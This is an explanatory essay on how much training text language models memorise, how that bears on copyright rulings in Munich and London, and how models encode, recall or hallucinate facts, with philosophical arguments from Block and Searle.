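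Both figures come from the best single run, after the team had tried different settings for each model. They show that the text can be recovered, but don't measure how often an ordinary user would come across it. The team mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily, and even then most of the experiments recovered 10 per cent or less. A small percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced is about 3,700 words.

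Low scores from commercial models are especially hard to interpret because a deployed model's weights can contain text that the model declines to output, as Ahmed et al. and Liu et al. both found.

### Why extraction gives only a lower bound

Failure to extract a passage doesn't prove that it is absent, even in a model that never refuses, because a different prompt might work. Llama 3.1 70B scored about 12.5 per cent on Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. Exact matching also rejects a passage with one altered word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that allowing small differences raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent.

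The threshold of 0.1 per cent leaves out weaker traces too. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues replaced it with a comparison between two books by the same author, one from the training data and one published after training. They counted a passage from the older book as memorised if Llama 3.1 70B gave it a higher probability than any passage in the newer book, excluding older text that the newer book quotes. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. The least likely of the memorised passages had a probability of around 10⁻²¹. At a thousand tries a second, producing one of them would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. By the same standard, the model had memorised practically none of another novel, *Killer Instinct*.

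The figure of 68.5 per cent therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the novel can be read straight out of the weights. A probability of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token passage corresponds to 70 bits of surprisal. The weights hold some information about the wording of such a passage, since the model predicts it better than comparable new prose, but 70 bits are still missing. At the 0.1 per cent threshold, only 10 bits are missing.

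### What an average hides

Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3. If all the books were the same length, this average could mean that the model held 0.6 per cent of every book, or that it held 1,200 books in full and none of the other 198,800. The results for individual books look much more like the second case. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of the sequences in their training data, but such averages don't show how much of Kadrey's or Coelho's novels a model has memorised.

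The tests suggest that models store a few much-copied works almost completely and very little of the rest word for word, as one would expect if the weights have room for only a small part of the corpus. None of these tests included V4-Pro. It has more than 20 times as many weights as Llama 3.1 70B, so it could have stored many more whole books, but the results for *The Alchemist* show that guessing from size is unreliable.

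## Is a memorised text inside the model?

Llama 3.1 70B can write out *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost perfectly, but nobody can find the first chapter in its weights. Whether the book is "in" the model matters a good deal in court because copyright law gives authors control over copies of their work.

People who argue about whether a model contains a text mean different things by "contain". Some mean that the model stores a copy in a specific place, like a file on a disk. Some mean that a person could reconstruct the text from the weights by some method, however awkward. Others mean that the model readily produces the text when an ordinary user asks for it. Developers usually say that the weights hold only statistical patterns, which occasionally happen to regenerate a text.

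### Trying the meanings on a poem

| Case | Can anyone point to the poem? | Can anyone recover it? | Is that easy? | What supplies the wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compressed file of the poem | The file, but not always each line | Yes | Yes | The file |
| A person who knows it by heart | No | Yes | Yes | The person's memory |
| The digits of pi | Only with a position as long as the poem | In principle | No | The position |
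| A prompt that includes the poem | Yes, in the prompt | Yes | Yes | The prompt |

Requiring a memorised text to have an identifiable location in the model is too strict a test. Someone who recites a whole poem on hearing its title plainly has it in memory, though nobody can point to the part of their brain that holds line nine. Some compressed files fail the same test. The arithmetic code for the Danube sentence is 0100, and no single digit in it stands for "Black", because each token narrows a range and the whole number identifies the final range.

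Saying that a model contains a text whenever some method could reconstruct it is too generous. If the digits of pi behave like random digits, as they seem to, every poem occurs in them somewhere, written as numbers. But an eight-digit number typically first turns up around the hundred-millionth digit, so it takes about eight digits to write down where it is. A poem that fills 1,200 digits would have a position about 1,200 digits long, and whoever supplies the position has in effect supplied the poem. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar point when he mocked the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced. He joked that if you measure a toothpick precisely enough, in the right unit and the right code, you can read that day's *New York Times* off it. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) discusses the joke at length.

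A model can also output a text it has not memorised if the text is in the prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann typed the opening monologue of a *Star Trek* series into a prompt and asked ChatGPT to repeat it, which it did. It did just as well with a parody they had just made up. Its repetition of the monologue is therefore no evidence that the monologue is in the weights, although it may well be.

Saying that a model contains statistical patterns is compatible with every other meaning of "contain". A pattern can be as general as the usual length of a cat's whiskers or as specific as one word following another in the first sentence of a novel by Douglas Adams. A model that learns enough of these specific patterns has memorised the novel.

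### Where the information comes from

In the two cases where the poem isn't really there, the person asking has already supplied it. Cooper and Grimmelmann make the same distinction between a memorised article, whose information comes from the model, and the toothpick, whose information comes from the prompt. So a text counts as being in the model only if the output carries more information about it than the prompt did.

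Good guessing also adds information, so a fair test has to subtract that as well. The measure that Morris and colleagues used for memorisation can do this if the prompt goes into both terms:

bits supplied by the weights = *H*(*x* | prompt, reference) − *H*(*x* | prompt, reference and trained model)

If the prompt includes the text *x*, the trained model and the reference model, which was not trained on *x*, both predict it almost perfectly, so the trained model's weights provide almost no extra information about *x*. The same is true of a page of pi's digits if the reference model can calculate them.

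A long prompt can still be evidence that the model contains the text. Llama 3.1 70B needed 800-token prompts to reproduce most of *Beloved*, but those prompts were the preceding pages of the novel, and a reader who had never seen the book couldn't continue from them word for word. At the other extreme, researchers at Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "book" forever. After a while it stopped and produced a near-exact copy of an online biography of the novelist Holly Black, though the prompt contained no information about her.

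Choosing among outputs also supplies information. A tester who runs a prompt a thousand times and keeps the one correct answer has contributed about 10 bits, since log₂(1,000) is roughly 10. If monkeys at typewriters ever produced *A Tale of Two Cities*, all the information would have come from whoever picked it out of their output, so the monkeys do not contain the book.

Any passage therefore has two relevant numbers, the bits the weights supply and the bits still missing. For the least likely of the memorised passages in *The Da Vinci Code*, 70 of roughly 200 bits were missing, so the weights supplied about 130. That is far too many for coincidence but too few for sampling to recover the passage. Such a passage is partly in the model, although the law tends to require a yes-or-no answer.

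### The argument that the model is a copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue for a yes under United States law. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed by any method, now known or developed later, and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine.
2. People have obtained near-exact copies of substantial parts of particular training texts from models, with prompts that did not supply those parts.
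3. Matches of that length are too improbable to be chance, so the information must have been in the weights.
4. The weights keep it in a stable form, and the law does not care about the format.
5. A model that has memorised a work is therefore a copy of that work.

The conclusion applies only to works a model has memorised. Even then, the copy can be lawful, for instance as fair use. Cooper and Grimmelmann take no position on who should win the lawsuits.

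The claim about format dates back at least to 1908, when the Supreme Court held that player-piano rolls were not copies of the music, partly because nobody reads them as sheet music. Congress brought the rolls under copyright the next year. A JPEG file is also an unreadable string of numbers until a program displays it. Cooper and Grimmelmann concede that a computer can list and search a folder of JPEGs, while nobody can list what a model has memorised. They think this limits what people know about the model, not what is in it. They compare the model to the scrolls buried by Vesuvius in AD 79, which held their text through centuries when nobody could read it.

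A harder objection is that a model's output is random, so the same prompt can produce the memorised text on one occasion and something else on the next. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply with an imaginary jukebox that plays the chosen record only half the time, though the record is always inside. Their reply seems right at 50 per cent, but they accept that a probability merely above zero is not enough, and they give two different standards for how high it must be. One requires a probability high enough to rule out coincidence, and the other requires retrieval to work reliably enough of the time. The *Da Vinci Code* passages meet the first standard and fail the second, so the essay doesn't settle whether a model that contains them is a copy.

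Developers deny that their models contain any text to retrieve. In January 2024 Anthropic told a court in Tennessee that its model Claude stores parameters that represent statistical correlations, and "not the texts of the training data". OpenAI has argued the same in Germany. This is correct for most of the training data, because the weights are too small to hold it. The weights also have no separate place for each text. But neither point shows that the weights contain no text, and developers still have to explain how a model can reproduce several thousand consecutive words of a novel.

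More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI are pending, and American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of what it has memorised. They have only rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), Cooper and Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented AI companies in some of these cases, find little help in the copyright statute or earlier cases. They expect courts to treat a model as a copy of a particular work only where the work is straightforward to extract. They call that result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law.

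A rule that counts a model as a copy of a text only if the text can be extracted from it could give inconsistent results. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to refuse requests for song lyrics but publishes an earlier version of the weights without the refusals. The two versions could hold almost the same information about the lyrics, but only the published version would count as a copy. A new extraction method could also turn a model into a copy without any change to its weights. However, a rule based on bits in the weights would be very hard for a court to apply, and it might cover models from which no reader could ever get a usable page.

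### Song lyrics in Munich

Munich's regional court issued the first major ruling that a language model contains copies on 11 November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over nine lyrics, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers put simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, to GPT-4 and to chatbots they had set up on GPT-4o with web search off. The answers were recognisably the lyrics, with some changes.

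OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked these answers by trying prompts repeatedly and telling the chatbots they were experts who knew every lyric. To show that a user can make a model output anything, it submitted a prompt with 13 riddles, each with a one-word answer. One asked for the surname of the German goalkeeper Manuel Neuer, which is also a form of the German word for "new". Another asked for the abbreviation of the Bank for International Settlements, BIS, which is German for "until". Strung together, the answers formed two lines from "Atemlos" and two from another of the songs.

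The judges thought the riddles helped GEMA, and the information test supports their view. OpenAI needed about 175 words of instructions to get 13 words of lyrics, and the instructions determined all 13. GEMA's questions supplied little more than a title. Calling the chatbot an expert adds no words of the song, and even a thousand attempts would add only 10 bits, whereas a 200-word lyric contains several hundred bits.

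From there the court reasoned much as Cooper and Grimmelmann do, and cited them. The court found that chance could not explain texts that long and complex, and that the lyrics were fixed in the weights even though nobody could isolate the part that held them. A progressive JPEG also spreads a picture's information through the file. Similarly, an MP3 counts as a copy although it discards part of the sound. It made no difference whether the process was called storing, copying or, in OpenAI's wording, reflecting what the model had learned. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court also refused to apply the exception for text and data mining. That exception covers copies that developers make while assembling a corpus, but not copies that end up in the model.

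LG München I went further than its evidence when it stated that the model had taken in the lyrics completely, since the outputs differed from the originals in places. GEMA attributed those differences to the random choice of tokens, which is possible, but weights that lack some of the words could produce the same outputs. The court didn't need to claim that the lyrics were complete, because recognisable reproduction was enough under the law it applied.

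German scholars disagree about the ruling. Förster (2026) cites Hofmann, who finds it convincing at its core, and Peukert, who objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work. Peukert's objection is strong for a single weight, which contributes to countless texts, but weaker for all the weights together, because they make one song's words very probable after its title while leaving an unfamiliar song's words improbable.

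OpenAI has appealed, arguing that the judgment misunderstands the technology because models store no copies of training data that anyone could simply call up, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). The case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the appeal as pending before Munich's higher regional court. The lower court has since ruled the same way against Suno, which makes a music-generating model. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports that in July 2026 the judges found an unlawful copy where a simple, open-ended prompt could retrieve the whole work. That is close to the test Lemley and Cooper expect in America. In the OpenAI case, the court had treated retrieval with simple prompts only as proof of a copy, and said that a copy exists even if retrieving it takes special knowledge. Suno also plans to appeal.

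### Terabytes of pictures in London

A week before the first Munich ruling, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith reached the opposite result in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). The case concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Stability AI had trained it abroad, partly on photographs from the agency Getty Images. After Getty dropped several claims, its remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into Britain. The judge disagreed. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), she wrote that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are purely the product of learned patterns and features.

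Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability* gives the figures that Stability's expert put to the court. One of the training datasets took up about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times the size of the 3.44-gigabyte file that holds the weights. If an average picture takes 100 kilobytes, the dataset held 2.2 billion pictures, and an equal share of the weights would be about 12 bits per picture. That is too little to store a photograph, so the model cannot hold all the pictures.

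But a model need not divide its space equally among its training pictures. A file of 3.44 gigabytes has room for about 34,000 pictures of 100 kilobytes. Even if training could use only a hundredth of that space for particular pictures, 340 would fit, and the ratio would still be 64,000 to 1. Stable Diffusion does hold at least one picture from its training data. When researchers gave an early version the name Ann Graham Lotz, it produced a slightly grainy, slightly shifted copy of a training photograph of her. Cooper and Grimmelmann use this example to show what memorisation looks like. The copy doesn't show that the model holds any of Getty's photographs, and someone would have to test those to find out.

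The ratio also says little about language models. V4-Pro's corpus is only about 165 times as large as its weights.

The judge did not have to decide whether the model stored the training pictures, because both sides accepted that its weights hold no visual information from them, as Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that the model counted as an infringing copy because making it would have infringed copyright, whether or not it stored anything. So the court heard no dispute over extraction like the one that decided the Munich case. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the Suno judgment directly contradicts the London one. Their statements about models do conflict, but the judges had very different evidence. A British court that saw a model reproduce a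 claimant's work when prompted with its title might well decide differently.

Getty received permission to appeal on the "infringing copy" point in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal hearing is set for 2026. Because the question of storage was conceded at trial, the appeal may not produce a ruling on whether a model can contain a work.

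### Blurry pictures, encyclopedias and libraries

Outside the courts, people mostly answer this question with a comparison. In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, which explains well why a model can misquote a source while keeping its gist. But a JPEG is blurred all over, so the comparison predicts that a model should reproduce every book roughly and none exactly. In fact, Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter* and almost none of *Sandman Slim*. Cooper and Grimmelmann amend the comparison by making some parts of the picture sharp. It still fails for outputs that match no original, such as their example of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, because sharpening or blurring an existing picture would not produce them.

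Another popular comparison, the "lossy encyclopedia", improves on the JPEG by emphasising facts. But it suggests that a model keeps facts and loses wording, when models can also reproduce some novels and lyrics verbatim. It also suggests that a model has entries. A reader can see when an encyclopedia has no entry for a village, but a model has no list of entries to check and may produce a fluent paragraph about the village anyway.

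The social scientists and psychologists Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans proposed in 2025 that large models are a cultural and social technology, comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. On this view, a model is a way for people to use what other people have worked out, and treating it as an independent mind is a mistake. The comparison is about a model's role in society, so a judge can't use it to decide whether nine lyrics are in the weights. The older technologies also differ in whether they preserve people's words. A library keeps the books it acquires, while a market price can reflect what thousands of traders know without preserving anything they said. A model preserves some of its training text and reflects some without preserving it. Developers now train models partly on text that models generated and on rewards for correct answers, so the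 comparison can mislead by suggesting that everything in the weights came from people.

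## When does a model know what its training text says?

A model that can write out a sentence may still be unable to answer a question about it. In the earlier example, "The Danube flows into the Black Sea", a model recites the sentence if it correctly continues "The Danube flows into the". It encodes the fact if its weights link the river to the sea in any form, and recalls the fact if it can say where the Danube ends when asked. It uses the fact if it can work out, for example, which sea a bottle dropped into the river at Vienna would reach. Two experiments from 2023 showed how much better a model can be at some of these tasks than at others.

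### Facts that models could only repeat

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on made-up facts about imaginary celebrities, each written in 30 versions. Some facts always put the description before the name, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne." Given descriptions like this one, the model produced the right name 96.7 per cent of the time, but given the names, it produced the right description 0.1 per cent of the time. Other facts always put the name first. Given the descriptions from those facts, GPT-3 gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

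Next-token training explains this fairly well. Training on the sentence makes "Uriah Hawthorne" more probable after the title, but it doesn't teach the model to predict the title from the name. The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the failure came from what training had stored.

The effect was weaker with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. Given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33 per cent of those cases, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name him as her son. Berglund and colleagues suspected that few web pages mention the mother first, but they couldn't check this without GPT-4's training text.

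The wording of the training text can matter as much as its order. The capacity experiments described earlier used biographies in many different wordings, and an earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li shows why that was necessary. They wrote one six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 invented people, with the details in a fixed order. Models trained on these biographies predicted the first token of each detail with over 99 per cent accuracy. The researchers then gave the models the same question test as in the capacity experiments, asking only about people who hadn't appeared in the training questions. Accuracy was 9.7 per cent, and much of that came from birth dates, which always followed the name directly. Larger models and more than a thousand passes through the text didn't help. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy rose to 96.6 per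 cent.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's internal state at various points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2 per cent of the time until just before the employer appeared, when it became almost perfect. The model had apparently linked the employer to the details before it, such as birth date and university, and not to the name, which is all a question supplies. With five shuffled biographies per person, the classifier was nearly perfect as soon as the name had appeared. Varied biographies of some people even improved the model's answers about people who had only one biography.

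Models trained on real text see most important facts in many wordings and often in both orders. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders nearly removed the difference between forward and reverse questions. The models had learned that one relation can be the inverse of another, and failed on reverse questions only because of the order of the training text. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues changed the training data and raised a billion-weight model's accuracy on reversals from almost zero to 50 per cent.

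Such fixes may not give the model a single fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models whose training had overcome the reversal curse and found signs that they stored two separate entries, one for each direction. In the large commercial models, the curse now has only a modest effect. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded when the questions followed the order of the source, and 74 per cent when they reversed it. Thinking before answering cut that gap from 9 points to 2.

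### Encoding and recall in large models

The GPT-5 figures come from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study of 13 models from Google and OpenAI. The researchers collected 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

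There were two tests of encoding. In one, the model received the article's text up to the word "bassist" and continued it. In the other, it received the same text followed by a question about the bassist's name. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either test, without thinking, in more than half of eight attempts. It counted as known if the model correctly answered each of four questions, without the article, in more than half of the attempts. Two questions asked for the bassist and two for the band, in different wordings.

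These tests sort every fact into one of five profiles. The table shows what each profile would mean for Bobby Paterson and the share of all facts that fell into it for three models. Gemma 3 27B is a Google model with 27 billion weights.

| Profile | What the model does | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Can't name Paterson even with the article's text, and fails the questions | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
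| Recall failure | Names him with the text, but fails at least one question even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Recall with thinking | Names him with the text, and passes all four questions only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Direct recall | Names him with the text, and passes all four questions without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Inference without encoding | Can't name him with the text, but passes all four questions with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

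The strongest models had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. When they did think, the models trained to do so recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly. For GPT-5, this was 21.5 of 33.7 percentage points.

Increasing model size mainly improved encoding. Encoding failures fell from 85 per cent of the facts in the smallest Gemma 3 model, with a billion weights, to 23 per cent in the 27-billion version, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent. The larger model had stored far more facts but had trouble recalling many of them.

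Rare facts showed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the articles and 94.5 per cent from the least visited fifth. But it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts in the first group and only 63.3 per cent in the second. The wording of the question made no detectable difference in any of 104 comparisons. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, by contrast, could do almost nothing with a biography that appeared in their training text in only one form.

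### Why thinking helps with a simple fact

It is surprising how much thinking helps a model answer questions such as who played bass in a band, since they don't require several steps of reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons. The first is that the extra computation helps even when the generated text contains no useful information. They replaced the notes that Gemini 2.5 Flash generates before answering with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA Verified, the test of short factual questions mentioned earlier, accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent with the repeated phrase. The benefit shrank when the repeated text exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

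Empty text never helped as much as real notes, in which the model often listed related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name with thinking switched off, but with thinking on it listed all the kings and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then took the related facts from the notes, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and put the rest into the prompt with thinking switched off. The model again answered Birendra, which it didn't do when given dummy text of the same length.

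False facts in the notes can also lead the model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, answers were right 41.4 per cent of the time when every fact in the notes was correct and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Part of that gap exists because hard questions produce more mistakes in both the notes and the answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

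Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't recall what they know as well as they could by default. Telling them to think step by step improves their recall, though they don't need this instruction for mathematics or coding. Further training can also improve their recall.

### Is nearly everything really encoded?

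Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. Suppose it had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each test or question. It would then encode 99 per cent of the facts but know only 66 per cent, even though all the tests and questions were equally hard. Real results aren't independent, and GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17 per cent of the facts it had encoded. So the gap is real, but it is probably smaller than a third.

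Guessing could inflate the encoding figure. The models had around 100 words of context from the articles, from which a well-informed reader can sometimes work out the next name. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the band Oasis, which played its first concert at the Boardwalk. A model that had never stored this fact could still have inferred it if it knew that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

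The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to remove completions that looked guessable, and a name like Bobby Paterson is hard to guess. The smallest Gemma passed the encoding test for only 14.3 per cent of the facts, so most of them weren't obvious from the context. But larger models are also better at guessing. A stronger check would use articles written after the models' training ended, as the extraction researchers did with Wikipedia passages.

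The choice of source matters even more. Developers favour Wikipedia as training text and other websites copy it freely, so the opening paragraph of an article is about the most favourable place to look for encoded facts. But scores on Bojie Li's questions about little-known museums and researchers still rose steadily as models grew, as one would expect if many obscure facts are missing from the weights. Encoding may therefore be nearly complete for the openings of Wikipedia articles but far from complete for the rest of what people have written, which would fit the capacity limit that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

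V4-Pro fell well short of full marks on the weights-only part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, even though every answer appears in Wikipedia. The test includes only questions that were difficult for models, so the score is weak evidence of how well V4-Pro would do on an average Wikipedia fact. It also can't show whether V4-Pro had failed to store the answers or failed to recall them.

Calderon and colleagues also infer that the link between the two names must be stored in both directions, because the models did as well on reverse questions as on direct ones when they could choose from four options. This conclusion seems too strong, since the options include the band's name. The model could start from "Love and Money", recall that Bobby Paterson was the bassist, and pick that option using only the forward link. Coda-Forno and colleagues' evidence for two separate entries also suggests that a model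 can have one direction without the other.

### Why models state falsehoods fluently

When a model is asked for a fact it can't recall, it often gives a wrong answer in the same confident style as a right one. Researchers call such answers hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an older DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

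A model learns the form of sentences that give someone's date of birth because they occur millions of times in a corpus, but a particular person's birthday may occur only once, and no pattern connects it to the name. Pre-training rewards the model for predicting such sentences, which nearly always contain a specific date, so the model gives a date even if it hasn't learned the right one.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Their argument uses a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If 20 per cent of the birthdays seen so far have appeared only once, then roughly 20 per cent of the next ones to appear will be new. The model cannot know these new birthdays, but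 if it predicts text well overall, it will still state dates for them.

The later paper generalises the argument by using the model to classify statements as true or false. Half the statements are true and half are false, and a statement is classified as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate in this classification. For birthdays it has no information about, the model can do no better than chance, an error rate of one half, so nearly all the birthdays it states will be false. The result applies even if every sentence in the corpus is true.

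But this limit applies to predictors, and developers can train a model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for errors on arithmetic or on facts that appear more than once. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how people grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". So a model, like a student in an exam, scores higher on average by guessing a birthday, with a one-in-365 chance of being right, than by admitting that it doesn't know.

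A test can remove that incentive by taking points away for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) does this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. The revised version drops questions that had become too easy.

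In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results from around the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68 per cent, but a net score of 46. This implies that it got about 22 per cent wrong and left about 10 per cent unanswered or partly answered. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and its published rates imply that it got only about 59 per cent right but about 5 per cent wrong. When Fable 5.1 didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for Carbon and 4 per cent for the related Gemini 4 Argon.

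Developers can therefore largely train models not to give fluent but false answers, at least on short questions of this kind. Accuracy is also rising. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made SimpleQA Verified by correcting an older OpenAI test and trimming it to 1,000 questions, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported scores on it of 54.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. But ranking by accuracy alone would have put Fable 5.1 ahead of Carbon and hidden the difference in how often they make things up.

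### A machine of stored answers and a room of rules

All these tests judge a model by what it outputs. Two philosophers argued long before language models that good output isn't enough.

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine built to pass an hour-long typed conversation. Its programmers have written down every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and copies out the next line. It would talk as well as a clever person, but Block thought it plainly had no intelligence, since it only looked things up, and that any intelligence in its replies was the programmers'. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

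An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. A message of 15 words is about 20 tokens, and at four bits of surprise per token there are about 2⁸⁰ plausible messages of that length, or a million billion billion. That is about 200 billion times the number of bits V4-Pro's weights can store. The model can't hold even a one-bit reply to each message, so if it responds sensibly to most of them, it must be doing something other than looking up replies. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used an argument of this kind in 2007 to defend conversation as a test of intelligence, since a machine small enough to exist has to generalise to pass.

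Block anticipated the objection that his machine would be too large to build, and thought it missed the point. He was arguing against defining intelligence as the ability to behave sensibly, and a counterexample to a definition doesn't have to be buildable. The limit on how much a model can store therefore doesn't affect his philosophical conclusion, but it does rule out the suspicion that an actual model is Block's machine. A model can still get a high score on a published test of a thousand questions by looking up the answers, because its weights could easily hold them all, which is why testers keep some questions private.

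John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) describes a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he passes out good answers by following rules that mention only the shapes of the characters. He doesn't understand the questions or his answers. Searle argued that running a program can't by itself produce understanding, because a computer running a program has nothing that the man lacks.

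Many critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the man, the rules and the notes together might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the whole rule book and work outdoors, and still wouldn't understand a word. Some suggested that a robot with cameras and arms could connect the symbols to the world, but he replied that the cameras would just supply more symbols. Other critics distrust the intuition itself, because intuitions about a man with a book may be a poor guide to a process as large as a language model's. At one operation per second, a man working through V4-Pro's calculations by hand would need about 3,000 years to produce a single token.

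The capacity limit doesn't affect Searle's argument, because his rule book doesn't list answers and could be arbitrarily short and general. Finding that a model calculates its replies would not count against his argument, because the man in the room calculates his too. Better recall would not count against it either, since the man could answer all four questions about Bobby Paterson, in both directions, without knowing that any of them was about a band.

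### Reliability, justification or use

One can say that a model knows a fact without claiming that it understands in Searle's sense, but it isn't obvious what "knows" should require. Knowledge is traditionally defined as true belief with a good justification. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a justified belief can be true only by luck, and philosophers have argued since about how to fix the definition. Whether a model has beliefs at all is also in dispute. In practice, we have to decide what should count as evidence that a model knows something.

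Justification is a hard standard for a model to meet. Its weights don't record which document it learned a fact from, such as where the Danube ends. If a user asks for a source, the model generates the citation the same way it generated the answer, so the source may be real or made up. Most people couldn't say where they learned about the Danube either, but we usually still accept that they know.

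Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. This suits models better because testers can measure reliability. In the November figures, among answers that were simply right or wrong, Gemini 4 Carbon was right about 93 per cent of the time, against about 76 per cent for Fable 5.1. Although Fable 5.1 had more right answers overall, a given answer from Carbon deserved more trust. But the figure depends on the questions. A model may be almost perfect on capital cities and hopeless on village museums, and it isn't clear which group a question about a small-town football club belongs to.

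Calderon and colleagues' standard, robust use, requires a model to answer correctly in every wording and in both directions. This separates knowing from reciting, which the biography experiments showed was necessary. Applied strictly, though, the standard would exclude much of what people know. Someone who can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is still knows who Cruise's mother is. People also sometimes recall a name only after thinking of related things, much as Gemini did with the kings of Nepal. The standard is also lenient in one respect, because none of its four questions requires the model to do anything with the fact.

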